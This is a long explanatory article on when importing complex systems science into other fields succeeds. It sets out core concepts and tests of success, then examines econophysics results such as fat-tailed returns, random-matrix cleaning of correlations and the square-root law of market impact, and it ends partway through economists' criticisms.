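# When importing complex systems science into a new field pays off and when it fails

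## What does importing complex systems science mean, and what counts as success?

Complex systems science studies systems with many interacting parts, where the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the individual parts. The field has older roots, but *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of its methods, dates the current surge of interest to the 1980s. Since then, physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have carried its ideas into economics, biology and other fields that already had their own methods. An import is the use of a model, method or concept from one field in another, the host field, which has its own data, questions and standards of proof. Some imports became routine in their host fields, while others caused great excitement and then failed when people checked them. One of the newest host fields is multi-agent AI safety, which studies harms that arise from interactions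 among AI systems rather than from a single system.

### The basic concepts

Researchers have never agreed on exactly what "complex" means, as *Challenges in Complex Systems Science* (2012) acknowledges. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a rough definition in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*. In a complex system, the parts vary a good deal in what they do, and what each part does depends strongly on the others. This excludes a shelf of books, which don't affect one another, but includes motorway traffic. Each driver reacts only to the cars nearby, yet a jam can form without an accident or roadworks and drift backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards.

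A **power law** is a distribution with no typical size. Height does have a typical size, and most adults are within a few tens of centimetres of each other. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, according to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, whereas the largest American town has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest. In a power law, the frequency of size x is p(x) = C/x^α, where C is a constant and α sets how fast frequency falls as size increases. If α is 2, doubling the size always makes a thing four times rarer, whether the comparison is between towns of 10,000 and 20,000 people or cities of one and two million. A power law forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but a line that looks straight is weak evidence by itself. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) reports doubts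 that the simple law captures the whole pattern even for cities, the textbook example.

A **phase transition** is an abrupt change in collective behaviour as a control parameter passes a critical value. Water cooled from 5 °C to 1 °C stays liquid, but at −1 °C it is ice, although its molecules are the same. McKenzie notes in *Emergence* (2025) that social scientists often call this sort of change a "tipping point". The standard simple model of a phase transition in physics is the Ising model, originally a model of a magnet. Each unit is either up or down and tends to align with (or oppose) the units it is connected to, while heat disturbs it at random. When a large grid of aligning units cools below a critical temperature, the ups and downs no longer cancel out; most units point the same way, and the whole grid becomes magnetic.

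Real atoms are more complicated, but physicists trust models this simple because of **universality**, the finding that systems with different details share the same large-scale law or exponent. Water, honey and air have very different molecules, but they flow according to the same equations, with different densities and viscosities. Shalizi describes a computer model in which particles travel along a square grid and turn at right angles after a head-on collision. Averaged over large regions, the model approximately obeys the equations of fluid mechanics and even produces sound and shock waves. However, the square grid makes the flow depend on direction in a way that no real fluid's does, and one fix is to use a hexagonal grid. So most details don't affect the large-scale behavior, but some do, and physics has powerful mathematics for working out which ones.

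Outside physics, that mathematics is mostly missing. Shalizi sees little reason to think that universality results apply to most complex systems, least of all to those whose parts adapt. McKenzie adds that even where universality holds, many different mechanisms can lead to the same large-scale behaviour, so a researcher cannot tell from a good match to that behaviour which mechanism is at work. For example, simulations that treat water molecules as rigid bodies carrying point charges reproduce water's phase diagram, sometimes in impressive detail, though real water molecules are neither rigid nor so simple. People who import models often appeal to universality to justify doing so, but it also weakens the evidence they usually offer.

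An outbreak of flu in a town shows how the remaining kinds of model differ. A classic model, which Shalizi sets out, tracks three totals: the susceptible S, the infected I and the recovered R, in a population of N. In each time step there are a·S·I/N new infections, where a measures how readily the disease passes between people, while a fraction b of the infected recover and a fraction c die. This is a **mean-field model**, because each person responds to the population average and not to particular neighbours. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1, and the number of infected people grows if a is larger than b + c and shrinks if it is smaller. A slight rise in a past this threshold turns an outbreak that would have died out into an epidemic.

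An **agent-based model** of the same outbreak gives each inhabitant explicit rules, and the modeller observes what the population does. If people meet at random, the simulation only reproduces the totals, including their chance fluctuations, and takes more work. The extra work starts to be worthwhile when people have addresses and meet their neighbours more often, or avoid anyone who coughs. Shalizi notes that such details are easy to add agent by agent but hard, sometimes nearly impossible, to write into equations for totals.

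The town's residents form a **network**, in which people are nodes and regular contacts are links. A node's **degree** is the number of links it has. A primary-school teacher has a high degree and a recluse has a low one. A node with an unusually high degree is called a hub. If the degrees follow a power law, the network is scale-free, with a few enormous hubs and a great many nodes with hardly any links.

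A **null model** keeps a system's uninteresting features and removes the proposed mechanism, to test whether the pattern still appears. The linguist George Zipf observed that the most common word in a text occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. Random typing produces nearly the same pattern without any contribution from the mind or from economy of speech. Perline (2015) studies this model in *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law*. Suppose a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar with equal probability. Each extra letter makes any given word 27 times rarer and multiplies the number of possible words by 26, so a word's frequency falls roughly as its rank to the power −1.01 (the exponent is −ln 27 / ln 26). Reproducing the power law is therefore only weak evidence for a theory of language, which also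 has to account for something that random typing does not produce.

### What a field can import

Philosophers who study how fields borrow from one another disagree about what is transferred, as Herfeld notes in *Model Transfer in Science*. *The flow of cognitive goods* (2019) includes methods, concepts and instruments, among other things. For judging results, it is enough to distinguish roughly between importing a tool, a model of a mechanism, and a general outlook.

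A tool is a way of measuring something or of getting a reliable quantity out of data. Examples include counting each node's links in a network and using statistics to tell real correlations between share prices from accidental ones. A tool can be useful even to people who reject everything else its importers believe.

A model of a mechanism needs more justification, because it is meant to explain how a pattern arises. The best-known example in network science is the model of Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert. Their network grows, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Together these two assumptions produce a scale-free network. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, treats the model as mathematics that can be used in any field, but the justification for using it, as Herfeld quotes him, "ultimately rests on the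 satisfaction of the construction assumptions in the new domain". A resemblance between the old and new systems may suggest the transfer but cannot justify it. Finding a power law does not justify it either, because the conventional wisdom, according to Newman, is that many different mechanisms produce power laws. A biologist who finds power-law degrees among proteins still has to find out whether new proteins tend to attach to well-connected ones.

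The outlook of complex systems science is a loose expectation that apparently different systems share properties, so that knowledge of one can help in studying another. No experiment could refute this expectation, and the only way to judge it is by the work it prompts.

In practice the three often arrive together. *Model templates* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2023) argues that scientists usually apply mathematics across fields already joined to a general concept and a set of typical questions, and scale-free networks are one of its main cases. This helps explain why such models spread so easily. But a host field may keep the network statistics, drop the growth mechanism and retain only a vague idea that hubs matter, so a single verdict on "network science in biology" would hide most of what happened to each part.

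Models also differ in purpose. *Econophysics* (Bouchaud, 2019), a short review by a physicist at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, sorts them into three types but acknowledges that the boundaries are blurry.

- *Phenomenological* models describe an observation concisely without necessarily explaining it. The standard example treats a share price as Brownian motion, a long run of small random steps. The idea dates from 1900 and is still the most widely used price model in financial mathematics, although it fails badly on large price jumps.
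- *Metaphorical* models illustrate a mechanism and make no attempt at an exact likeness. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people who would not mind a mixed neighbourhood still end up living in completely separate ones.
- *Realistic* models build the system from the bottom up, usually as agent-based simulations. In some of them firms and households follow plausible rules, and the simulated economy goes through business cycles and crises without any bad news from outside.

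Each type can fail differently. The Brownian model is wrong wherever prices do not follow Brownian motion. Schelling's model is meant to show that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, so checking it against a street map of Chicago would miss its purpose. A fairer test is whether mild preferences still produce segregation when rents, incomes and outright prejudice also affect where people live. Shalizi urges this kind of check on anyone who argues from a simple model.

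### A test of success

An import succeeds when its result survives a severe test, people trained in the host field use it, and it either answers a question they already had or predicts something they did not know.

The term "severe" comes from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) says that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would, with high probability, have exposed a flaw if there was one. Mayo's weaker principle, described in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023), matters just as much for imports. Under this principle, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws.

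Shalizi gives an example from chemistry. Certain mixtures form rotating spiral waves of colour, and a popular family of early models, the "Brusselator" and its variants, correctly predicted the spirals. That was a weak test, because chemists had designed the models with such patterns in mind. The models also implied that spirals would form only where the uniform mixture was unstable, and would then form spontaneously. But experimenters easily prepared a mixture that stayed uniform until someone touched it with a hot wire, and then it formed spirals. Chemists had to replace the models.

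Use by the host field is different from use by the importers. Around 2000 the American Institute of Physics gave econophysics its own number in the classification of physics papers, and *Development of Econophysics* (2021) describes physicists working on economic problems with colleagues from their own departments and publishing in physics journals. Such a literature can grow for decades without economists reading it. In evolutionary game theory, by contrast, biologists took players, strategies and payoffs from the economists' theory, reinterpreted them and, by Herfeld's account, gradually replaced them with their own constructions. That counts as use by the host field, and it is probably a better sign of success than faithful copying. *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science* (Herfeld and Peruzzi, 2026) likewise describes modification as what makes a model applicable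 in its new field.

The requirement about questions excludes results that are correct but interest no one. *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (2010) lists the questions economists typically raised in reply to econophysicists: why this model and not another, why existing models weren't good enough for the same facts, and whether one of them could be extended instead. Those are reasonable questions for a newcomer, but a host field can also be stubborn. Herfeld notes that economists have been more open to models that fit their existing commitments, such as the concept of equilibrium. So when a field ignores a well-tested result, anyone judging the import should find out why before calling it a failure.

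Citations and press coverage are easier to count than any of this, but they measure attention. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers that did and did not replicate in three large projects, which had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and general science. The papers that replicated had on average 153 fewer citations, according to UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*. The two economists suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to results they find interesting. Gneezy told the Times of San Diego that appealing findings also get more media coverage, which does not make them true.

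Publication in a good journal doesn't guarantee that a finding will replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen scoring methods, with a median of 49.3%. The study did not single out complex systems research, so these figures are a general warning and don't measure that field's failure rate.

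One cautionary case from complex systems science is a famous paper on "autopoiesis", or self-production, in which the biologists Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana presented a simulated chemistry whose membranes formed and sustained themselves. Shalizi recounts that it influenced theoretical biology, psychology and even sociology. No one seriously tried to reproduce it until the 1990s, when Barry McMullin found that the model as published did not give the published results. Varela's old code, later found among papers he had left in Chile, included a change to one reaction that the paper had not mentioned, and with that change the model did produce the results. The effect was real, but other fields had spent years building on a description that did not produce it.

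### Three cases, chosen with hindsight

Econophysics, the early Santa Fe Institute and network science in biology all date from the same fifteen years, 1984 to 1999. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico, incorporated it in May 1984, and it held its economics meeting in September 1987. The physicist H. Eugene Stanley introduced the word "econophysics" in 1995, and Barabási and Albert published their network paper in 1999.

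All three cases are famous and their outcomes are largely known, which limits what anyone can prove from them. A person who already knows which results lasted can nearly always find a feature the survivors share. The comparison omits imports that failed and were forgotten, and the research literature does not supply them because, as Herfeld observes, philosophers have mostly studied transfers that worked. The cases are also not independent. Bouchaud notes that people customarily date the physicists' entry into economics to the Santa Fe meeting of 1987, so two of the three share an origin. Finally, there are too few cases, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and three histories, even with several results in each, leave most of those combinations without an example.

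Statisticians would call this problem over-fitting. A model tuned to one set of data fits the accidents of that set as well as the general patterns, so its fit to that data overstates how well it will do on new data. The usual remedy is to test the model on data not used to build it. The conditions drawn from these three histories can be tested in the same way, by writing them down before the outcome is known and applying them to imports still under way. Multi-agent AI safety now has several such imports.

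## Which econophysics results lasted?

Most of the econophysics that people in finance still use is measurement. In the 1990s exchanges began selling records of every trade, and the physicists who analyzed them had long experience with large data sets and power laws. Their best results concern how often prices jump, how closely shares really move together, and how much a large order moves the price against the investor who places it. In each case economists, mathematicians or traders already had part of the answer, so the physicists' contribution is smaller than some of the early papers suggested.

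### Fat-tailed price changes

The Brownian model of share prices implies that price changes follow a bell curve. Changes many times larger than the curve's standard deviation (σ), a measure of its width, should almost never happen. For a single stock, a one-minute move of more than 4σ should happen about once every 16,000 minutes, or every two months of trading. Bouchaud's *Why do prices jump?* reports that such moves actually happen about once every 800 minutes, or every couple of days. A distribution with this many extreme values has "fat tails".

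Benoît Mandelbrot, a mathematician at IBM who later became famous for fractals, made fat tails an issue for economists in 1963 with a study of cotton prices. He proposed that price changes follow a Lévy-stable distribution. Distributions in this family keep their shape under addition, so if daily changes follow one of them, monthly changes follow the same one on a larger scale. All of them except the bell curve have power-law tails, in which the share of changes larger than x falls as x^−α, with α below 2. (This α counts everything beyond x, which makes it one lower than the exponent for the frequency of size x itself.)

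Mandelbrot estimated α for cotton at about 1.7. When α is below 2, the theoretical variance is infinite. The calculated variance then never converges as the records get longer, because sooner or later one new extreme change outweighs everything before it. Portfolio theory and most of the statistics that economists used assumed a finite variance, so the value of α mattered a great deal.

By the 1990s there was enough data to measure the tail exponent, α, well. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues, 1998) analysed every trade in every stock on three major American markets over two years. For changes between 2 and 100 standard deviations, it found an α of 3.1 for rises and 2.84 for falls. With α at 3, a change twice as large is eight times rarer, whereas at 1.7 it would be only about three times rarer. Because α is above 2, the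 variance is finite. Mandelbrot was right about the fat tails but had proposed the wrong family of distributions. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (Bouchaud, 2026) accepts this in an otherwise admiring account.

Economists had found some of this earlier. Dennis Jansen and Casper de Vries estimated tail exponents for American stocks in 1991, and theirs were also above 2, though Stanley (2002) presented the exponent as "newly discovered" and apparently universal. Economists also had a standard way of producing fat tails, Robert Engle's ARCH model of 1982. It lets the size of price changes vary over time, so that calm and turbulent periods alternate, and a mixture of narrow and wide bell curves has fatter tails than a single one. Mandelbrot had noticed this alternation too, and Bouchaud himself writes of the "discovery (or rediscovery)" of both the fat tails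 and the alternation. The physicists added far more data, a tail measured over a much wider range, and the claim that the exponent is the same everywhere.

That last claim has held up worst. It found some support outside rich countries when *Inverse cubic law of index fluctuation distribution in Indian markets* reported an exponent near 3 for one-minute and daily changes in Indian share indices. However, *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) cites many published cases of assets with a different exponent or no power-law tail, and concludes that the cubic pattern cannot be called a law. Part of the difficulty is that only the rarest events carry information about a tail, which makes power laws easy to misjudge, as biologists later learned with networks.

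None of this matters much to a bank that sells options, which needs to know that extreme moves are common and come in clusters. In the classic Black–Scholes theory of option prices, the seller can cancel all the risk of an option by trading the underlying share continuously. With fat tails, a sudden jump leaves the seller with a loss that trading could not have prevented. Sellers charge for this risk, so options against extreme moves cost more than Black–Scholes implies. Bouchaud (2026) describes how models of turbulence, in which activity fluctuates on many time scales at once, contributed to the "rough volatility" models now used to price such options. The cause of the jumps is less clear. Many large moves have no identifiable news behind them, and *Why do prices jump?* says in its standfirst that after years of work "we still aren't sure".

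### Separating real correlations from noise

A fund manager who wants to spread risk has to know which shares tend to rise and fall together. For 400 shares there are 79,800 pairs, each with its own correlation. Five years of trading gives about 1,300 daily returns per share, or 520,000 in all, which is only six or seven for each correlation to be estimated. Many of the estimates must be wrong, but it is hard to tell which.

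Random matrix theory approaches this with a null model. It asks what the table of correlations, the correlation matrix, would look like if the shares had no true correlations at all. The answer is in terms of eigenvalues. Any correlation matrix of N shares can be broken up into N special portfolios, whose returns are uncorrelated with one another over the period of the data. Each portfolio's eigenvalue is its variance, on a scale where a single share has variance 1. If the shares were truly independent and the data endless, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1. With only T days of data they spread out by chance, and in 1967 the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far. When N and T are both large, the eigenvalues fill a band between

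λ± = (1 ± √(N/T))².

For 400 shares and 1,300 days, N/T is 0.308 and its square root is 0.555, so the band runs from about 0.2 to 2.4. One portfolio can therefore look twelve times as risky as another with the same true risk.

Physicists already knew this mathematics because Eugene Wigner had used random matrices in the 1950s to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. In 1999 two groups applied it to shares and published in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters*. Laurent Laloux, Pierre Cizeau, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Potters studied 406 S&P 500 companies over 1,309 days. After they adjusted the noise band for the variance due to the few largest eigenvalues, about 94% of the eigenvalues fell inside it. The largest eigenvalue was some 25 times the band's upper edge, and its portfolio held nearly equal amounts of every share, so it represented the market as a whole. Vasiliki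 Plerou and colleagues at Boston University studied half-hourly returns of the 1,000 largest American companies and also found that most eigenvalues behaved like those of a random matrix, while a few large ones did not. The group later showed that several of the exceptions corresponded to recognisable industries.

The finding exposed a problem with the standard way of building portfolios, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. His method takes the correlations as given and finds the mix of shares with the least risk for a chosen return. This requires inverting the correlation matrix, which gives each special portfolio a weight proportional to 1 divided by its eigenvalue. The portfolios at the bottom of the noise band have the smallest eigenvalues, so they get the most money, even though they look safe only by chance.

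If returns are roughly normal and the manager uses T days of data on N shares to find the portfolio with the lowest variance, the variance she calculates is about (1 − N/T) times the true minimum, while the variance she gets is about 1/(1 − N/T) times that minimum. With N/T at 0.308, these factors are 0.69 and 1.44, so her portfolio will have about twice the variance she expects. With as many shares as days, the calculated risk falls to zero. Practitioners already knew that optimised portfolios did worse than expected, and Richard Michaud had complained in 1989 that the method maximises errors. The 1999 papers showed which parts of the matrix contained the errors, which suggested how to remove them.

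The simplest remedy, called clipping, keeps the eigenvalues above the band, replaces each of the others with their average so that the total variance stays the same, and rebuilds the matrix. Clipping is crude because it also removes some real but weak correlations whose eigenvalues fall inside the band. Current methods correct each eigenvalue by a different amount. They use the shape of the whole spectrum to estimate how much variance each special portfolio is likely to have in new data, then replace the measured variance with that estimate. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, who work in economics and statistics, developed much of this approach under the name "nonlinear shrinkage", while Bouchaud, Potters and Joël Bun developed closely related estimators in physics.

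Cleaning correlation matrices is probably the clearest case of finance adopting a method from econophysics, though not all of the method came from physics. Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards a common value, comes from the statistics of the 1950s, and Ledoit and Wolf's earlier linear version owed nothing to physics. Cleaning also has limits that no formula removes. True correlations change over time, often at the worst moment, and fat-tailed returns can push eigenvalues outside the band expected from noise by chance. Markowitz's method also needs forecasts of each share's return, which are even harder to estimate than correlations, and cleaning does not improve them.

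### The square-root law of price impact

When a pension fund buys a large block of shares, its own buying pushes the price up. To limit this, the fund splits the purchase into many small "child" orders and feeds them into the market over hours or days. The whole purchase is a "metaorder", and the average price change while it is being carried out is its impact. The classic economic model, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, predicts that impact is proportional to size. The data mostly point to the square root instead:

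I = cσ√(Q/V).

Here Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the whole market's daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility, and c is a constant not far from 1. Take a share with a daily volatility of 2% and a c of 0.84, the average in Tokyo. An order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.84 × 2% × √0.01, or about 0.17%. An order four times as large moves it by 0.34%, only twice as much, whereas a proportional rule would give 0.67%. *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Bouchaud, 2024) reports that, surprisingly, the impact also hardly depends on how many pieces the trader cuts the order into or how long the trader takes, provided the order is not too large a part of the trading at the time.

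Traders had a rule of this form before physicists took it up, and the risk consultancy Barra was selling a square-root cost model by 1997. Physicists went further and claimed that the exponent is a universal constant, like those in phase transitions. They then spent two decades trying to measure it.

Bouchaud's *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact* explains that a trading firm loses money if it uses the wrong rule for impact. Suppose a firm fits a proportional rule to orders of 1% of daily volume. For an order a hundred times smaller, that rule predicts a tenth of the impact that the square root gives, so the firm will act on weak signals that are not worth the cost of trading. A firm that assumes a square root where impact is proportional makes the opposite mistake and trades too heavily when its signals are strong.

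### The Tokyo survey

Until recently, most of the evidence came from the private records of particular hedge funds, which outsiders could not check and which did not represent the market as a whole. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) instead uses data on every order for every stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. Each order carried a code for the virtual server that sent it, and the two physicists used these codes to work out which trading desk placed each order. They treated a desk's successive market orders (orders that trade at once at the best available price) in the same direction as one metaorder. This is an approximation, because a desk may act for more than one investor.

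The exchange reassigned the codes in 2015, so Sato and Kanazawa treated the periods before and after as separate data sets. They estimated the exponent for 942 liquid stocks in the earlier period and 1,357 in the later one, using more than 100,000 metaorders for each estimate. The 2,299 estimates had a mean of 0.489 and a standard deviation of 0.071.

To explain why the mean was slightly below one half and why the estimates differed between stocks, Sato and Kanazawa built a null model in which the square-root law held exactly. They kept the real times of all the orders, shuffled whether each metaorder was a purchase or a sale, and generated artificial prices from the exact law plus random noise. They then estimated the exponent as they had for the real data, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The simulated mean was also 0.489, so the method produces estimates that are slightly too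 low, and correcting for this brings the real mean to 0.500, give or take 0.002. The simulated estimates had a standard deviation of 0.062, so chance accounts for most of the differences between stocks.

If the null model is right, the gap between 0.071 and 0.062 leaves room for true differences between stocks with a standard deviation of about 0.035. This is small, and Sato and Kanazawa call the null model too simple to capture everything about impact. The evidence is weaker for individual traders. Across 1,293 active trading desks the mean exponent was 0.493, but the null model gave 0.521, so the same correction would lower the mean to about 0.47. The Tokyo data strongly support an exponent close to one half for all stocks and most kinds of trader, but it is harder to say whether the exponent is exactly one half for every trader.

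The survey also tested two theories in which the impact exponent should vary from stock to stock, one by Xavier Gabaix, Stanley and two colleagues, and the other by J. Doyne Farmer, Austin Gerig, Fabrizio Lillo and Henri Waelbroeck. Both start from the fact that metaorder sizes are fat-tailed. The Gabaix theory predicts an impact exponent of β − 1, where β is the tail exponent of metaorder volumes, and the Farmer theory predicts α − 1, where α is the tail exponent of the number of child orders. Since β and α are typically about 1.5, both theories give the right average, one half, and for years this looked like good evidence for them. But β and α differ between stocks, which allows a stricter test. Under the Gabaix theory, for example, a stock with a β of 1.8 should have an impact exponent of 0.8. Sato and Kanazawa plotted the predicted exponents against the measured ones for all the stocks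 and found no correlation, so both theories failed this test.

Gabaix and colleagues also used the square root to explain the cubic tail of price changes. If impact grows as √Q, then in suitable units a price change larger than x takes an order larger than x². The share of orders that large falls as (x²)^−β, which is x^−3 if β is 1.5. The Tokyo result contradicts their explanation of the square root but not this derivation. However, β varies, so the derivation doesn't always give a cubic tail.

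### Tests in other markets in 2026

Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares. The American data feed does not identify traders, so Vasaikar grouped stretches of mostly one-sided trading into 1,012 artificial metaorders. The main analysis fixes the exponent at one half. When Vasaikar let it vary, the best estimate was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This rules out proportional impact (an exponent of 1), but not an exponent of 0.4 or 0.6.

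Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) report in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* that the square-root law still appears when researchers randomly shuffle the trader identities in the Tokyo data and rebuild metaorders from the scrambled records. Finding the law in orders reconstructed from anonymous data therefore does not show that actual investors' orders follow it, because groups of unrelated trades would have given the same result.

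A stronger challenge comes from Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where every account's orders are public. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) studied 465,000 large orders that traders had announced in advance and 4.3 million that they had not. For the announced orders the exponent was about 0.32, so quadrupling an order's size raised its impact by a little over half instead of doubling it. Unannounced orders, which are more like those in Tokyo, did not follow a power law. Their impact was nearly flat for small orders, rose for medium ones and levelled off for large ones. Among orders of the same size, those that took longer also tended to move the price further, although impact is supposed to be almost independent of duration.

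These traders chose whether to announce, and the study covers only crypto futures, which trade around the clock. Barone and Lillo were studying the effects of announcing and did not set out to test universality. But their data cover 199 markets and, like the Tokyo data, identify accounts. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to call the square root a very accurate law of Tokyo stocks and a good approximation in many other markets than to call it a universal constant.

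### The Lillo–Mike–Farmer prediction

In stock markets, trades tend to be followed by others in the same direction, whether buying or selling, and this pattern can persist for thousands of trades. In 2005 Lillo, Szabolcs Mike and Farmer proposed that the cause was order splitting, in which investors divide a large order into many small ones. An investor who has cut a large purchase into 5,000 pieces will still be buying many trades later. The main alternative explanation was herding, in which investors imitate one another.

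Their theory predicts a number that anyone with the right data can check. Suppose the frequency of metaorders with L pieces falls as L^−(α+1). The chance that a randomly chosen trade belongs to a particular metaorder is proportional to that metaorder's length, so the chance that it comes from one with L pieces falls as L^−α. The same metaorder can still be running ℓ trades later only if it is longer than ℓ, and adding up the chances for all such lengths gives a total that falls as ℓ^−(α−1). If different metaorders are independent, the correlation between the directions of two trades ℓ apart falls at the same rate, so its exponent, γ, should equal α − 1.

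Anyone with ordinary market data could measure γ, but measuring α requires knowing who placed each order, and almost nobody outside the exchanges had that information. Sato and Kanazawa finally compared the two in 2023, using the Tokyo records. According to the American Physical Society (APS), they found a power-law tail in metaorder sizes with an exponent very close to 3/2. The Santa Fe Institute, where Farmer had worked on the theory, reported that the data confirmed the prediction and showed that order splitting explains the long runs. The theory could easily have failed this test, since it had predicted, eighteen years earlier, a relation between two quantities that researchers measure separately. Records from the same exchange later refuted the theory of impact that Farmer and Lillo had published with Gerig and Waelbroeck.

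The confirmation sharpens an old puzzle. Price changes are close to unpredictable, but if traders can predict that the next order will probably be a purchase, they should also be able to predict that the price will rise. Sato, Fujiwara and Kanazawa (2026) try to resolve this in *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox* by building the square-root law into the order-splitting model.

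### What explains the square root?

There is still no agreed explanation for the law. One possibility is that impact has little to do with trading, though Bouchaud rejects this in the column on Tokyo because the law held there for informed and uninformed traders alike. The argument for it is that a typical price change over a time T is proportional to √T. If an investor with a good forecast buys at a steady rate while the price moves as forecast, the quantity bought, Q, is proportional to T, so the price will appear to rise with √Q even if the purchases have no effect on it. Bouchaud notes that some researchers still consider the law an artefact.

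Bouchaud and colleagues favour a different account, the theory of latent liquidity, in which many potential sellers do not show their orders until the price gets close to the level they want. If the volume waiting to be sold grows in proportion to the distance from the current price, then the total volume a buyer must absorb to push the price up by x is proportional to x², so an order of size Q moves the price in proportion to √Q. The theory also predicts that impact is proportional to size for small orders and to the square root of size for larger ones. In Tokyo this change, if it happens at all, comes at sizes two or three orders of magnitude smaller than predicted. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The “double” square-root law*, found square-root impact even for single child orders. Bouchaud, who has argued for latent liquidity for 15 years, accepts that its mathematics may need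 "a complete overhaul".

The newest proposal, in Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), starts from the fact that prices are close to a random walk. Bonart argues that if prices are a random walk both with and without a given investor's trades, then that investor's impact must also add up like a random walk, and so grow with the square root of the number of trades. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, reply that this concerns the typical size of the fluctuations, whereas the square-root law is about the average price change in the direction of the order. For example, a player who wins or loses £1 on each toss of a fair coin is typically about £10 up or down after 100 tosses, but the average gain is zero.

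They support this with a counterexample. In a market with Lillo–Mike–Farmer order splitting and a simple response to each trade, prices are a random walk, but the impact of an isolated metaorder grows roughly as Q^0.75 and depends on how fast the investor trades. To produce the square root, market participants would have to recognise which anonymous trades belong to the same investor. Bonart's argument, though, concerns an investor's continuing stream of orders, so on one reading the square-root law should not hold for an order placed long after the investor's previous one. The three physicists say this seems to conflict with the records of their employer, Capital Fund Management, but they are checking again.

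In their preferred argument, M equal metaorders make up a day's volume V, and impact grows as size to the power δ. Each metaorder has size V/M, so it moves the price by cσM^−δ. If their directions are independent, the metaorders together contribute c²σ²M^(1−2δ) to the day's variance. Their share of the variance does not depend on M only when δ is one half. But this argument requires assuming that the share is substantial and the same for any M, and nobody has yet explained why it should be.

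Researchers also disagree about what happens after the order is complete. According to the October 2026 reply to Bonart, impact fades, almost to zero when the investor had no special information. In his column *Markets never forget*, Bouchaud argues that impact can keep prices away from fundamental value for a long time, and says that most financial economists disagree.

### What the lasting results have in common

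Exchanges record every trade because buyers and sellers have to settle, and this produces enormous amounts of data. A researcher who doubts a tail exponent or an impact curve can measure it again on next year's data or in another country. In Tokyo, a single stock provided data on over 100,000 metaorders. Each of these results is also a quantity that researchers can test against a specific expectation, such as the bell curve's one minute in 16,000 or the upper edge of the noise band.

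Whether a result lasts depends as much on its users as on the data. A fund that trusts a raw correlation matrix takes on more risk than it planned for, and a firm with the wrong impact curve pays more than it needs to on every trade. These users have no stake in whether econophysics succeeds, and they find out fairly quickly when a formula is wrong. Toy models of trading such as the Minority Game never faced this kind of check.

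However, financial losses expose wrong measurements more reliably than wrong explanations. A trader can profit from the square-root law without knowing where it comes from, and a bank can allow for price jumps without knowing what causes them. This may be why the measurements have lasted much better than the theories physicists built to explain them. The order-splitting theory is the exception, although data that could have disproved it only became available eighteen years after it was proposed.

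## Why did economists reject other parts of econophysics?

The best-known criticism of econophysics came from economists who liked it. In 2006 Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod published "Worrying Trends in Econophysics" in *Physica A*, the journal that carried much of the physicists' work. All four had little regard for orthodox economics, and they praised the research on financial markets, including the use of random matrices. But they worried that physicists had since moved into areas where data are much sparser and less reliable. They complained that physicists ignored existing economics, resisted rigorous statistics, expected to find universal laws and borrowed unsuitable models.

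Joseph McCauley, a physicist at the University of Houston, accepted part of this criticism in his *Response to “Worrying Trends in Econophysics”* and fiercely disputed the rest. Shalizi (2007), in *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?*, thought the criticism was fair but too mild. He had trained as a statistical physicist, and much of his essay tries to explain how his former colleagues went wrong.

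### Economics the physicists had not read

Some of the physicists' discoveries about companies were not new to economists. The four economists pointed out that their colleagues had known for many years that a few firms are enormous and most are small. Economists had also anticipated the finding that large firms' growth rates vary less than small firms' do, in the early 1960s.

Something similar happened with models of money. In 1998 three physicists published a model in which randomly chosen people give one another a fixed fraction of their money. The sociologist John Angle had been studying an equivalent model since the 1980s. *Colloquium* (Yakovenko and Rosser 2009), a review by a physicist and an economist, recounts that econophysicists learned of Angle's work only when Lux pointed it out in 2005. Angle also had a reason for the rule, a theory that inequality arises once people produce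 more than they need to survive, whereas the physicists who reinvented it gave little justification.

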